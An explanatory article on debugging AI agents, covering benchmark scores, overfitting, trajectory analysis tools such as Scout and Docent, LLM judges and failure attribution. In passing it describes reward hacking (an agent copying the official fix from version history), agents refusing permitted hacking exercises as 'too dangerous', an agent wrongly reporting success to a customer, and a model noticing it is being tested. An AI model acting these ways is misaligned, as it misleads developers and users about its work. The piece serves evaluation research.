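# Agent debugging tools and overfitting to benchmark leaderboards

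## Agents, benchmark scores and the cycle of improvement

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools, reading what they return and using the results to choose its next step. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and operate web browsers. Developers measure how good an agent is by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. Many of the scores are published on a leaderboard, a public ranking of agents or models. Developers also use the scores to guide their work. When an agent fails, they read the record of the run, often with special debugging software, then change something and run the benchmark again. Each round may make the agent better at its work, but it may also lead to overfitting, in which the agent gets better at the benchmark and at nothing else.

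*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) notes that the traditional definition of an agent, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, would include a thermostat. The paper treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its environment and goals are, the less supervision it needs, and the more the language model, rather than fixed code, determines what happens next.

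A language model alone only produces text. A harness turns it into an agent by adding prompts, tools and control code that carries out each tool call, returns the result to the model and stops the run at some limit. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, from LangChain, which sells software for building agents, lists the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the choice of tools and the flow of execution as design decisions. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out. A leaderboard position reflects both, and the same model may rank differently in another harness.

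### A bug that the agent half fixes

In an invented example, a public library tracks its loans with a small program, and a librarian files a bug report saying that members who return a book on its due date are charged a one-day late fee, both at the desk and on their monthly statement. The benchmark task gives the agent this report and the program's code, but not the four tests that the grader, here a program, will run afterwards. Two tests check that the wrong fee is gone, one at the desk and one on the statement. The other two check that the fix has broken nothing else: a book returned three days late must still incur three days' fees, and an early return must still incur none. The agent passes only if all four tests pass. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) grades changes to real software projects in much the same way, by running the projects' tests.

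One run goes like this:

1. The agent lists the program's files and reads the bug report.
2. It searches the code for `late_fee`. The search tool prints ten matches, all in `desk.py` and its test file, and the agent notes that `desk.py` is the only place where the program works out fees. In fact the tool never prints more than ten matches. An eleventh, in `statements.py`, is a second copy of the calculation.
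3. The agent opens `desk.py` and finds the fault: the code charges at least one day's fee if the return date is "on or after" the due date.
4. It writes a short script that returns a book on its due date. The script prints a fee, which confirms the bug.
5. It changes "on or after" to "after".
6. It runs the script again, and the fee is now zero.
7. It runs the tests in the desk's own test file, and all of them pass.
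8. It submits the change with a message that books returned on the due date no longer cost anything.

The grader then runs its four tests. Three pass, the statement test fails, and the task counts as failed.

The agent makes its mistake in step 2, and none of the next six steps reveals it. The agent finds a real fault, reproduces it, fixes it and checks the fix twice, but every check concerns the desk because step 2 led the agent there. Someone who reads the record backwards will find that each of these later steps looks sensible.

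The developers can't tell from a result of "failed" what to repair. They could blame the harness, whose search tool cuts the list at ten without notice, or the model, since the report mentions the statement and the agent never looked for the code that prints it. Perhaps the prompt should ask for a check of every symptom in a report. If the librarian had mentioned only the desk, the fault would arguably lie with the task, because nothing in it would have indicated that statements mattered.

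Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a single pass-or-fail result leaves out the actions, tool calls and reasoning that produced the outcome. These are kept in the trajectory, the full record of one run, which is also called a transcript, trace or log. It contains the instructions, model outputs, tool calls, results, final answer and grade. Kirgis and colleagues divide this record into inputs, execution and outputs. The library case shows why the inputs belong in it. The developers set the limit of ten matches in the harness, so a reader who has only the eight steps sees ten matches and has no reason to suspect an eleventh.

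An agent's closing message is weak evidence of whether it succeeded. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. A program can often check the outcome. When it cannot, the grader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades a trajectory by written criteria. Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. This is sensible advice for grading, but it means the grade will seldom show why an agent failed.

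### One attempt and many attempts

The same agent might pass the library task on its next try. Language models generate text partly by random sampling, so another run could begin with a search for "statement" and find the second copy at once. Anyone reporting a score therefore has to state how many attempts it covers. The usual figure, pass@1, is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the benchmark's tasks.

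*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced a stricter measure of success called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent passes a task 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the same agent's pass@5 is above 99.9%. Pass@5 is a fair measure of an agent's worth to a programmer who can discard four bad suggestions and keep the good one, but pass^k is more relevant to an airline's customer-service agent, because each passenger gets only one attempt.

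Developers do not know an agent's true success rate, only how many of its runs succeeded. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and then average over the tasks. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. This method is unbiased, whereas the simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, which gives 33% here, is too high on average. Over many repetitions of the ten runs, lucky counts raise the simpler method's result more than unlucky counts lower it.

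Averaging over tasks hides whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or consistently on the same ones, which matters for debugging. Suppose that two agents both have a pass@1 of 80%, but the first passes each task 80% of the time, while the second always passes 80% of the tasks and never passes the rest. Their pass^5 scores are 33% and 80%. The first agent can evidently do all of the tasks, so its developers can compare a successful run with a failed run of the same task and look for the point where they diverge. The second agent has no successful runs of the tasks it fails, so its developers should suspect a missing tool, a gap in the model's ability or a broken task.

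The independence of attempts is also an assumption. If one run leaves files behind for the next, or every run hits the same memory limit, the attempts succeed and fail together. Anthropic therefore recommends a clean environment for each attempt.

An agent that can reliably check its own work can retry until the check succeeds, which turns a good pass@5 into a good pass@1 at up to five times the cost. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues argue that scores should be reported alongside costs. Retrying would have done little for the library agent, though, because its own checks succeeded the first time.

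### Run, record, diagnose, change, run again

*Better Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) describes the improvement cycle LangChain uses. It is a vendor's account of its own method, but the steps are typical. The developers run the agent once before any edit to get a baseline. Scores by category show where failures cluster, and the trajectories show what went wrong. The developers then make one change at a time so they can tell which change helped, though they may change a prompt and a tool together if the two only work as a pair. They run the tasks again and check that the agent still passes the tasks it passed before. A person can do all this, or another agent can propose the changes and a person review them.

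Hill-climbing means keeping the changes that raise the score and dropping the others. The term comes from optimisation, and *An Engineer's Guide to AI Code Model Evals* uses the usual picture, in which each version is a point on a landscape, its score is its height, and the developers try to move uphill. The method is easy to apply because developers do not need to know why a change raises the score, but this also means they will keep changes that raise it for a bad reason.

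In the library case, suppose the developers make the search tool show a notice when it has cut off a list. The agent sees the notice, searches again and passes. Adding "Check every symptom in the report before you submit" to the prompt may also work. If they instead add "Late fees also appear in `statements.py`", the agent passes and the score rises by the same amount, but that line is useless on any other program. In the extreme, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, a lookup table of answers could score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

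Chance can also make an agent appear to improve. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, it will pass 16 on average, but the count will typically differ from 16 by about two on any given run. A developer who reruns the benchmark after a useless edit may well see a higher score and keep the edit. Anthropic nevertheless recommends starting with only 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, arguing that early changes tend to have effects large enough to see. That argument weakens as the agent matures and the effects shrink.

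The standard safeguard is a held-out set of tasks, which developers use only to check the result, not to choose changes. Overfitting, in the strict sense, means that a gain on the tasks that guided the changes shrinks or disappears on new tasks of the intended kind. The prompt line about `statements.py` would show up at once, because it would raise the score on the tasks that guided the changes but not on the held-out ones. The safeguard stops working if developers look at the held-out score after each change and keep whatever raises it, because the held-out tasks are then guiding the changes too.

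Because that definition includes the words "of the intended kind", whether an agent has overfitted can depend on what its developers say it is for. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the broader the claim for an agent, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the ones its developers work on. If the agent only needs to fix more bugs in the library's program, other bug reports about that program are enough. If it is meant to fix bugs in general, the developers need reports from programs they did not use, including programs that have changed since. To claim that it can program in general, they must hold out entire types of task, such as writing a new feature, and to claim general ability, they must hold out whole domains outside programming.

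### How a score and real success come apart

A score can part from success in at least five ways, and the library task can illustrate them all.

- **The task or the grader is wrong:** the report mentions only the desk, a hidden test checks the statement, and a sound repair of what the librarian asked for fails.
- **The change fits only these tasks:** the developers put the name of `statements.py` into the prompt.
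- **The developers trained the model towards the test:** its training data held the repaired program (the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in training data is known as contamination), or thousands of exercises in the benchmark's style.
- **The agent passed without doing the task:** it found the official repair in the project's version history and copied it, a case of reward hacking, which means earning the score by a route that does not do what the task was meant to require.
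- **The test omits what users need:** the repair passes all four tests, but the code is so tangled that the library's programmer refuses to accept it.

Only some of this is overfitting. The prompt line is the clearest example. Training on the answers is another, since the gain disappears on new problems. Training on exercises in the same style is harder to classify, because it may also make the agent better at new bug reports, even if it doesn't help with other kinds of work. An incorrect test involves no fitting, since it can fail a good agent before anyone has tuned it, which makes the score too low.

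The distinction matters in practice because a held-out set detects overfitting and little else. If the agent can also see the version history of the new tasks, it can copy there too, and both scores rise. Somebody has to read the trajectories to discover the copying. The tangled repair would also pass on held-out tasks if their tests ignore readability, and its trajectory might contain nothing suspicious. The developers would have to show the code to the library's programmer to find that fault.

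## How trajectory analysis libraries record and search agent runs

A developer can read the eight steps of the library run in a couple of minutes. Other runs can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), according to Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI systems behave. An agent that attempts 200 tasks five times each produces 1,000 runs. Trajectory analysis libraries are software for working through collections of this size. They store runs in a common format, search them for particular kinds of behaviour and put the findings into tables that developers can compare with the grades.

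UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces one such library, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built with the developer Meridian Labs. Transluce makes another, called Docent. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a procedure for this kind of work, with Scout as their example:

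1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Gather the logs in a database, removing incomplete runs and standardising the fields.
3. Explore the logs, beginning by hand.
4. Refine the original question into one with signals that a program or a model can detect.
5. Develop a scanner, which is their word for any automatic detector of a pattern in the logs.
6. Validate the scanner against labels from people or against facts that a program can check.
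7. Use the results, either to flag problems at once or for statistical analysis.

In their own tests of agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the scores were unexpectedly low. At first they asked only whether they could trust the evaluation. Then they read some low-scoring runs and found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so they could then measure how often the agents refused.

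Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles rather than a procedure. Evaluators should decide whether they are testing the inference from score to ability, from ability to usefulness, or from ability to safe deployment. They should confirm that the logs contain everything needed for the analysis. They should validate their labels against human judgement, preferably on examples that were not used to write the criteria. They should also measure how the labels relate to task outcomes.

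### Capturing a run

A library can search only what the harness recorded. Kirgis and colleagues warn that the model's inputs can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each supply part of them. They consider the model's reasoning during the run especially important to record, since an intention often appears there before the model acts on it. They also want the log to include the grader's input, criteria and decision. Without these, nobody can tell when a grader rejects a correct answer because of its format.

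How much of a run's record a reader needs depends on the question. The sequence of actions may be enough to show what an agent can do. To decide whether it cheated, a reader also needs the full instructions, because the same action may be allowed under some rules and forbidden under others.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies and found two main ways of capturing this information. Most systems record from inside the agent's own program. Developers add a wrapper, which is code that records a function's input and output each time the program calls that function. A wrapper around the library agent's search tool would record the query `late_fee` and the ten matches. If the developers instead placed the wrapper inside the tool, before the code that shortens the list, it would record all eleven matches, and the log would contain the cause of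 the failure.

The alternative is to intercept what crosses the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, such as a network connection or a gateway to outside tools. AgentSight, for instance, monitors an agent's exchanges with its model and its effects on the operating system without changes to the agent's code. This can reveal effects that the agent's own program didn't log. However, the intercepted data may show that a file changed without showing which part of the agent's plan the change belonged to. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine the two methods.

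They also found that logs usually contain inputs, results and timings, but less often the agent's reasoning or permissions. Later processing can't faithfully restore what the harness left out. The Watson system reconstructs a plausible chain of reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but this is a guess, and developers should not treat it as part of the record.

Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, contained a folder path with the word "benchmark" in it. The model could infer from the path that it was being tested, and researchers noticed this only later.

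### A common form and a common meaning

Harnesses rarely use the same log format, so a library needs to convert their logs. It usually does this with an adapter for each source, a short program that maps the source's fields onto shared ones such as prompt, message, tool call and result. Every new log format needs a new adapter. A prototype called FOAP uses a language model for part of the conversion, which handles changing formats better, but according to Wang and colleagues it succeeded less often as the events became more varied. FOAP keeps the original records beside the converted ones so a developer can check the conversion.

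Even a correct conversion may mislead. Suppose one harness counts every tool call as a step, while another counts every model reply, which may contain four calls. If both counts go in a field called "steps", a developer who compares the averages will conclude that the second agent is more efficient, although the two may have done the same work. Wang and colleagues make the general point that putting records from different sources under one type does not establish that they mean the same thing. Developers therefore need to know how each harness defines a field before they compare agents on it.

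### Scout: from transcripts to tables

Meridian Labs' documentation for *Inspect Scout* describes three main objects: transcripts, scanners and results. A scanner takes input from a transcript and returns a result. The results go into data frames, which are tables that ordinary statistical software can read. Developers can select a subset of transcripts, such as all runs on Cybench, and apply several scanners to it at once. They specify which parts of a transcript each scanner needs, and Scout loads only those parts. A result can include an explanation and references to particular messages.

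The simplest scanner searches for text. This works well on program output, because a computer prints the same "command not found" message whenever it lacks a tool. Agents' wording is less consistent. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals with the phrases "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found some, but other clear refusals contained none of these phrases, and the wording varied between generations of models. A text search can also flag messages that aren't refusals, since an agent may say it is "not able" to reproduce a bug.

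Dubois and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge. In Scout, the developer gives the judge a question and specifies the form of the answer, which may be yes or no, a number, a category or something more structured. They defined four categories: an honest attempt, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal. The judge read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

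The judge sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of classifying the transcript, until the prompt stated its task more clearly. Judges also report things that are not in the record, so Dubois and colleagues advise developers to make them cite the relevant messages and give an explanation before the label. Judges tend to overlook material in the middle of long transcripts. Splitting the transcript helps, but it can separate pieces of evidence that only make sense together. For instance, a judge that saw only steps 5 to 8 of the library run would miss the mistake in step 2.

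Scout's function for turning messages into text for a custom scanner leaves out system messages by default, so a judge checking for broken rules may never receive the rules themselves.

### Docent: exploring before counting

Scout's scanners are most useful to someone who already knows what to look for. Docent offers more help with discovering what to look for. It can summarise transcripts, search them for a behaviour described in plain language and group similar findings. A developer who asks why an agent fails might get one group of runs with missing software and another in which the agent gave up early, without naming either category beforehand. The size of a group is only a rough guide to how common the behaviour is, because the search may have missed other cases.

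For counting, Transluce's *Docent* offers judges with written criteria, tools for refining those criteria, and a restricted form of SQL, the standard database query language, according to its documentation index. SQL queries can answer exact questions, such as each model's average score, without a judge. People can also label runs and use the labels to improve a judge.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents a way to make such analyses easier to check. An analysis plan is a Python script, usually written by a coding agent, that others can read, edit and run again. One example finds tasks on which a new model does worse than an old one, then compares a failed run of the new model with successful runs of the old one. Transluce used it to study Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, on which GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex in the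 same harness. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page that summarises Transluce's work, reports that the newer model scored lower because it ran out of time in 49% of runs, against 29% for the older one.

The page attributes the drop to time-outs and not to performance, but slowness is a real defect, rather than an artefact of the test, if users face a similar deadline. The case also shows a risk of cleaning data, because the developers would have lost the explanation for the drop if they had discarded the timed-out runs as incomplete.

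### What carries over to another agent

A library's scanners can be reused across agents when they depend only on the common form of a transcript. For example, a scanner written to find refusals in hacking exercises will also run on customer-service conversations. Scout can import runs from Inspect (AISI's own testing platform), the coding agent Claude Code, several tracing products and custom sources. Docent imports runs from Inspect, Harbor and NeMo Gym, or captures them with its own tracing code.

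A scanner that uses a model as a judge can give wrong answers. Dubois and colleagues extended their definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandoned an exercise and called it unsolvable, but on a benchmark with broken tasks, such an agent may be correct. Changing the judge model can also change the judge's answers, so they recommend validating the whole scanner again after a switch.

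Commercial tracing products overlap with these libraries mainly in recording. With LangSmith, developers mark functions in their code, and each marked call produces a timed entry linked to the call that triggered it. Wang and colleagues leave closed commercial services such as LangSmith and Arize AX out of their list of tools, so their survey has no direct comparison. A large share of the open-source tools they list also concentrate on recording and monitoring, though some, including Langfuse and Arize Phoenix, evaluate runs as well. Scout can read traces from LangSmith and Phoenix, so a team can keep its existing recorder and add Scout for scanners, human labels and tables of results.

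### Checking a judge against people

Suppose the developers have 1,000 trajectories, and in 20 of them (2%) the agent relied on a search list that the tool had cut short. Their judge flags 90% of the runs with this behaviour (its recall) and 5% of the runs without it (its false-positive rate). It will therefore flag 18 of the 20 real cases and 49 of the other 980 runs. Of the 67 flagged runs, 18 are real cases, so the judge's precision is about 27%.

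Precision depends on how common the behaviour is. If it occurred in 30% of the runs, the same judge would flag 270 real cases and 35 false ones, for a precision of 89%. Accuracy is even less informative for rare behaviour. In the original example, the judge labels 949 of the 1,000 runs correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would label 980 correctly.

If the developers treated all 67 flags as correct, they would estimate that the behaviour occurs in 6.7% of runs, more than three times the true figure. They can correct the estimate if they know the judge's error rates. Let f be the share of runs flagged, r the recall, e the false-positive rate and p the true share. Then f = rp + e(1 − p), so p = (f − e) / (r − e). Here that is 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%.

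The developers have to estimate the error rates from a labelled sample, and small errors in those estimates can change the result a lot. If they put the false-positive rate at 4%, the formula gives a true share of 3.1%, but at 6% it gives 0.8%. With only 100 labelled runs that lack the behaviour, an error of two percentage points would be ordinary. It is simpler to read all 67 flagged runs and throw out the false alarms.

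The judge also missed two real cases among the 933 unflagged runs. If the developers read 67 of these runs as a check, they will find neither case about 86% of the time, and may then conclude that the judge misses nothing. Dubois and colleagues suggest scanning a larger collection when a behaviour is rare, or starting with a broader scanner and sorting its results by hand.

Whether a judge's misses or false alarms are worse depends on the purpose of the analysis. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. A few confirmed incidents are enough to show a danger, and people can quickly dismiss false alarms, so the judge should above all avoid misses. An analysis of how a behaviour affects success has to control both kinds of error.

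Measured accuracy varies widely with the question. For refusals, Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples. F1 combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence but attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced it. A researcher on the project supplied the labels, which the paper justifies by describing refusals as fairly objective. After reviewing the results, the team reworded one category and tested the new version against the same labels. This is hill-climbing again, and a fresh set of labels would have guarded against overfitting.

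Kirgis and colleagues asked whether failed runs on an airline customer-service benchmark revealed mistakes by the agent or faults in the tasks. They labeled 50 tasks by hand and compared their labels with those from two judges and from a separate manual check by a team at Amazon.

| Compared with the manual labels of Kirgis and colleagues | Tasks flagged as faulty | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
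| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Amazon's manual check | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and over a quarter of Sonnet's were wrong according to the manual labels from Kirgis and colleagues. Those labels are open to question. Kirgis and colleagues did their manual check after the judges had produced a first list, which may have brought their labels closer to the judges'. For this reason, Dubois and colleagues advise keeping human raters unaware of the judge's answers. They also advise using several raters when a question is subjective. The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, while Sonnet agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 40.

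### Linking labels to outcomes

Once the developers trust their labels, they can compare them with the grades. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If agents tried to copy the official repair only in runs that failed anyway, the copying has not inflated the score. If a supposed cause of failure occurs more often in passed runs than in failed ones, the criteria may be badly written.

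The next step is to calculate a risk ratio, the success rate with the behaviour divided by the success rate without it. In the example, suppose 5 of the 20 runs with a shortened search list passed, against 686 of the other 980. The success rates are 25% and 70%, so the ratio is 0.36. If the developers had used the judge's 67 flags without checking them, the 49 false alarms would have raised the 25% rate to about 58% and the ratio to about 0.83, making a serious problem look minor.

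Even the correct ratio does not show that the shortened list caused the failures, because large programs produce long lists of matches and may also be harder to repair. Statistical models can adjust for differences between tasks and agents, but Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

Researchers can often test whether a problem causes agents to fail by fixing it and running the agents again. Docent showed that agents on InterCode, a benchmark used to assess cyber risk, were calling software packages that the test environment lacked. When Transluce added the packages, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. This is much better evidence that the missing packages caused failures than a count of error messages, because agents may recover from some errors and, after others, fail for unrelated reasons.

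An experiment can also begin in the middle of a run. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Docent as a system for both analysing agent behaviour and intervening on it. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes one form of intervention in AGDebugger, which saves checkpoints as several agents work together. A developer can return to a checkpoint, edit a message and let the agents continue from there. With the library agent, the developers could go back to step 2, add a notice that one match is missing and see whether the agent now finds `statements.py`. They would have to resume both the original and the edited version several times to allow for chance. They would also need to restore the files and everything else the agent had changed, which is impossible if it has already sent an email to a real customer. Testing every step would be slow, so much research aims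 to identify the likely source of the failure first.

### Objections about reliability and cost

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using LLM judges repeats the problems of grading at another level. If a long, complicated run can lead to errors by the original grader, it can also lead to errors by an LLM judge with a complicated list of criteria. Someone then has to evaluate the judge, and perhaps the method of evaluating it.

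They reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent reader. They claim only that it provides information the grades lack, not that it must be perfect. If the judge cites messages, its mistakes are also easier to find, because a person can look up the passage.

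The measurements only partly support this reply. The airline judges helped narrow a search, but their flags needed checking. Human labels ended the regress in practice, but the two human teams disagreed on nearly a fifth of the tasks. Dubois and colleagues also list as open questions how much judges worsen on longer transcripts and how much their answers vary when given the same logs again. The claim that reading is the easy part is therefore least certain for very long runs, where people most need the help.

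The second objection is that strong models are expensive, and developers may need to run one over the same million-token trajectories several times while they refine their criteria. They could spend that money on more tasks or more attempts instead.

Kirgis and colleagues answer that a judge reads the full record only a few times, whereas an agent's model processes its growing context at every step. In a 100-step run that grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, the agent's model processes about 10 million tokens in total, while a judge reads 200,000 per pass. Discounts for recently processed text narrow the difference in cost. One pass over 1,000 such runs still takes 200 million tokens, so it makes sense to refine the criteria on a small sample. Dubois and colleagues began with 10 transcripts, then added 10 more and reused the first results.

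Kirgis and colleagues also argue that reading a few logs closely yields more information than additional runs. They offer no measurements to support this, and it can't hold for every question. A developer will learn more from logs about why an agent keeps failing the same tasks, but needs more runs to tell whether a rise from 70% to 72% is real.

### Shared formats and published logs

Kirgis and colleagues call for log formats that tools can share, though they see some value in the current variety because it keeps the field from settling too early on a poor standard. Wang and colleagues also want shared definitions of terms such as message, tool call and delegation. They call these definitions "semantic contracts" and would give them version numbers so developers can tell when one has changed. They also suggest removing one type of record at a time to see which analyses still work. This would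 show what a harness must record for a given purpose and what it could leave out to save storage or protect private data.

Outsiders can use these methods only if they can get the logs. The SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench leaderboards have begun to release logs with their scores, and Kirgis and colleagues want this to become standard for new models and benchmarks. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known faults, because these findings are now scattered across papers, blogs and social media.

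Developers may be reluctant to publish logs because they may reveal trade secrets or personal information, and because a trajectory that solves a task may end up in the next model's training data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. That would limit the risk of contamination, but readers without access would still have to trust the evaluators' account of the logs.

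## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

Labels and risk ratios describe many runs at once, but a developer repairing one failed run needs to know which step caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, which agent took that step. Researchers call this task failure attribution. It is difficult because an agent may continue long after its mistake without any sign of trouble, as in the library run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts this with conventional programs, which often report an error where they fail.

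### The decisive step

Suppose a theatre uses an agent to handle ticket changes. A customer with three tickets for Friday wants to move to Saturday and sit in three seats side by side. The theatre allows only one change per booking. The run goes like this:

1. The agent looks up booking "41". The tool replies that booking numbers begin with a letter.
2. It looks up "B41" and finds the three tickets.
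3. It asks for Saturday's free seats. The tool lists D4, D5, D7, F1, F2 and F3.
4. It tells the customer that D4, D5 and D7 are side by side and offers to book them.
5. The customer agrees, and the agent changes the booking.
6. It asks for a group ticket. The tool refuses because the seats are not side by side.
7. It prints three single tickets instead.
8. It tells the customer that everything is ready.

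The grader checks the seats and fails the run. The agent makes its first error in step 1 but corrects it at once. The last visible symptom is the refusal in step 6, after the agent has used up the only change. The run went wrong at step 4, where the agent overlooks the gap at D6.

The usual test for a decisive step is counterfactual: would the run have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly here? Correcting step 1 would only have saved a step, since the agent would still have misread the list. Correcting step 4 would have put the customer in row F. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTRACER*, express this formally. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let R(τ, t, a′) be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct action a′ and letting the agents continue from there. The decisive step of a failed run is then

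t* = min { t : Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1 }.

(The paper's printed formula has success and failure the wrong way round, but its text and algorithm agree with this version.)

The formula takes the minimum because several steps may pass the test. If the agent had looked at the seat numbers again in step 5, before changing the booking, the run would also have succeeded. Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and that step isn't always the best one to fix. For example, a check before every booking change might prevent more failures than a clearer seat list.

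A perfect action can also rescue a run at a step where the agent did nothing wrong. If the seat tool has an option to show only adjacent seats, using that option in step 3 would have prevented the failure, so step 3 is decisive if the formula is read literally. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for a minimal correction that fixes a local error without giving away the solution, but a person or model still has to judge what counts as an error.

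Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, define this step slightly differently, as the first failure from which the agent never recovers. They disagreed with the existing label for one run from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for failure attribution. The lead agent had recovered from the labelled mistake by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one, and the run failed only after it later invented a file path. A method can therefore be marked wrong on one benchmark for an answer that would be correct on another.

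### How failures unfold in coding agents

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, from seven models in three harnesses. They located three points in the runs: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered (which they call lock-in), and the first visible sign of trouble. In the theatre run, these are steps 4, 5 and 6. Across the runs they studied, the medians were about steps 7, 12 and 16, and the median run length was 27 steps.

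The interval between error and lock-in varied widely. About 39% of the runs locked in at the decisive error itself, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder, the command failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error message came 21 steps after the mistake.

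Of the successful runs, 71% also contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but in 92% of successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal before lock-in, compared with only 37% of failed runs. The first error in a record is therefore a poor guess at the cause of a failure, and developers may gain as much from getting an agent to respond to error signals as from preventing the original error.

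Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of decisive errors to agents that ignored, forgot or misread information they already had, and 33% to a lack of knowledge or ability. The models date from 2025, so these shares may differ for newer ones.

### Asking a model to name the step

Who&When contains 184 annotated runs by teams of agents. An automatic method assembled the teams for 126 of them, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which a lead agent directs specialists. The benchmark introduced three ways of prompting an LLM judge to find the decisive step. The judge can read the whole run at once and name the step. It can go through the run step by step and stop when it finds the decisive mistake. Or it can use binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake until one step remains.

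In 2025, models used as judges were much better at identifying the agent responsible for a failure than the step where it occurred. Zhang and colleagues gave several models the whole run at once, without the correct answer to the task. GPT-4.1 named the right agent in 59.5% of the automatically assembled runs and 37.9% of the hand-built ones, but the right step in only 21.9% and 3.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 did better on steps, with 38.8% and 19.0%. Identifying the agent is easier partly because a run involves only a few agents, each of which may take many steps.

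In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) later tested all three strategies with GPT-4o, again without giving it the correct answers.

| Strategy | Right step, automatically assembled teams (mean 9 steps) | Right step, hand-built team (mean 52 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Binary search | 22.2% | 4.6% |

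Each strategy has a weakness. A judge that reads everything may choose a conspicuous symptom, such as the refused group ticket. A judge that reads step by step may stop at an error the agent is about to correct. Binary search cannot recover once the judge picks the wrong half. A 64-step run requires six choices, so a judge that picks the correct half 80% of the time will find the right step in about 26% of runs (0.8⁶).

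Having a second model verify the diagnosis helps. ErrorProbe does this and reached 38.6% and 21.8% on the same two sets with GPT-4o.

### Checking a run against explicit rules

AgentRx, a tool from Microsoft, gathers evidence for the judge. A model first writes constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should meet. Some come from the tool descriptions and the organisation's policy, and others from the task and the steps so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. A program checks what it can, such as whether a required field is present, and a language model checks the rest. AgentRx logs every violation with its step and evidence. The judge then reads the log and the run and names the critical step.

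In the theatre run, the policy might require the customer's agreement before any change to a booking. The guard applies only in step 5, where the agent calls the tool that changes bookings. The customer has agreed, so the assertion holds and nothing goes into the log. After step 3, the model can use the seat list to write a new constraint, that seats offered as side by side must have consecutive numbers in one row. The finished log might look like this:

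| Step | Violated constraint | Where it comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A booking number begins with a letter | Tool description | The agent entered "41" |
| 4 | Seats offered as side by side are consecutive | Seat list in step 3 | D6 is not on the list |
| 5 | The new seats match the customer's request | Task | The agent booked D4, D5 and D7 |
| 6 | A group ticket needs adjacent seats | Tool description | The tool refused |

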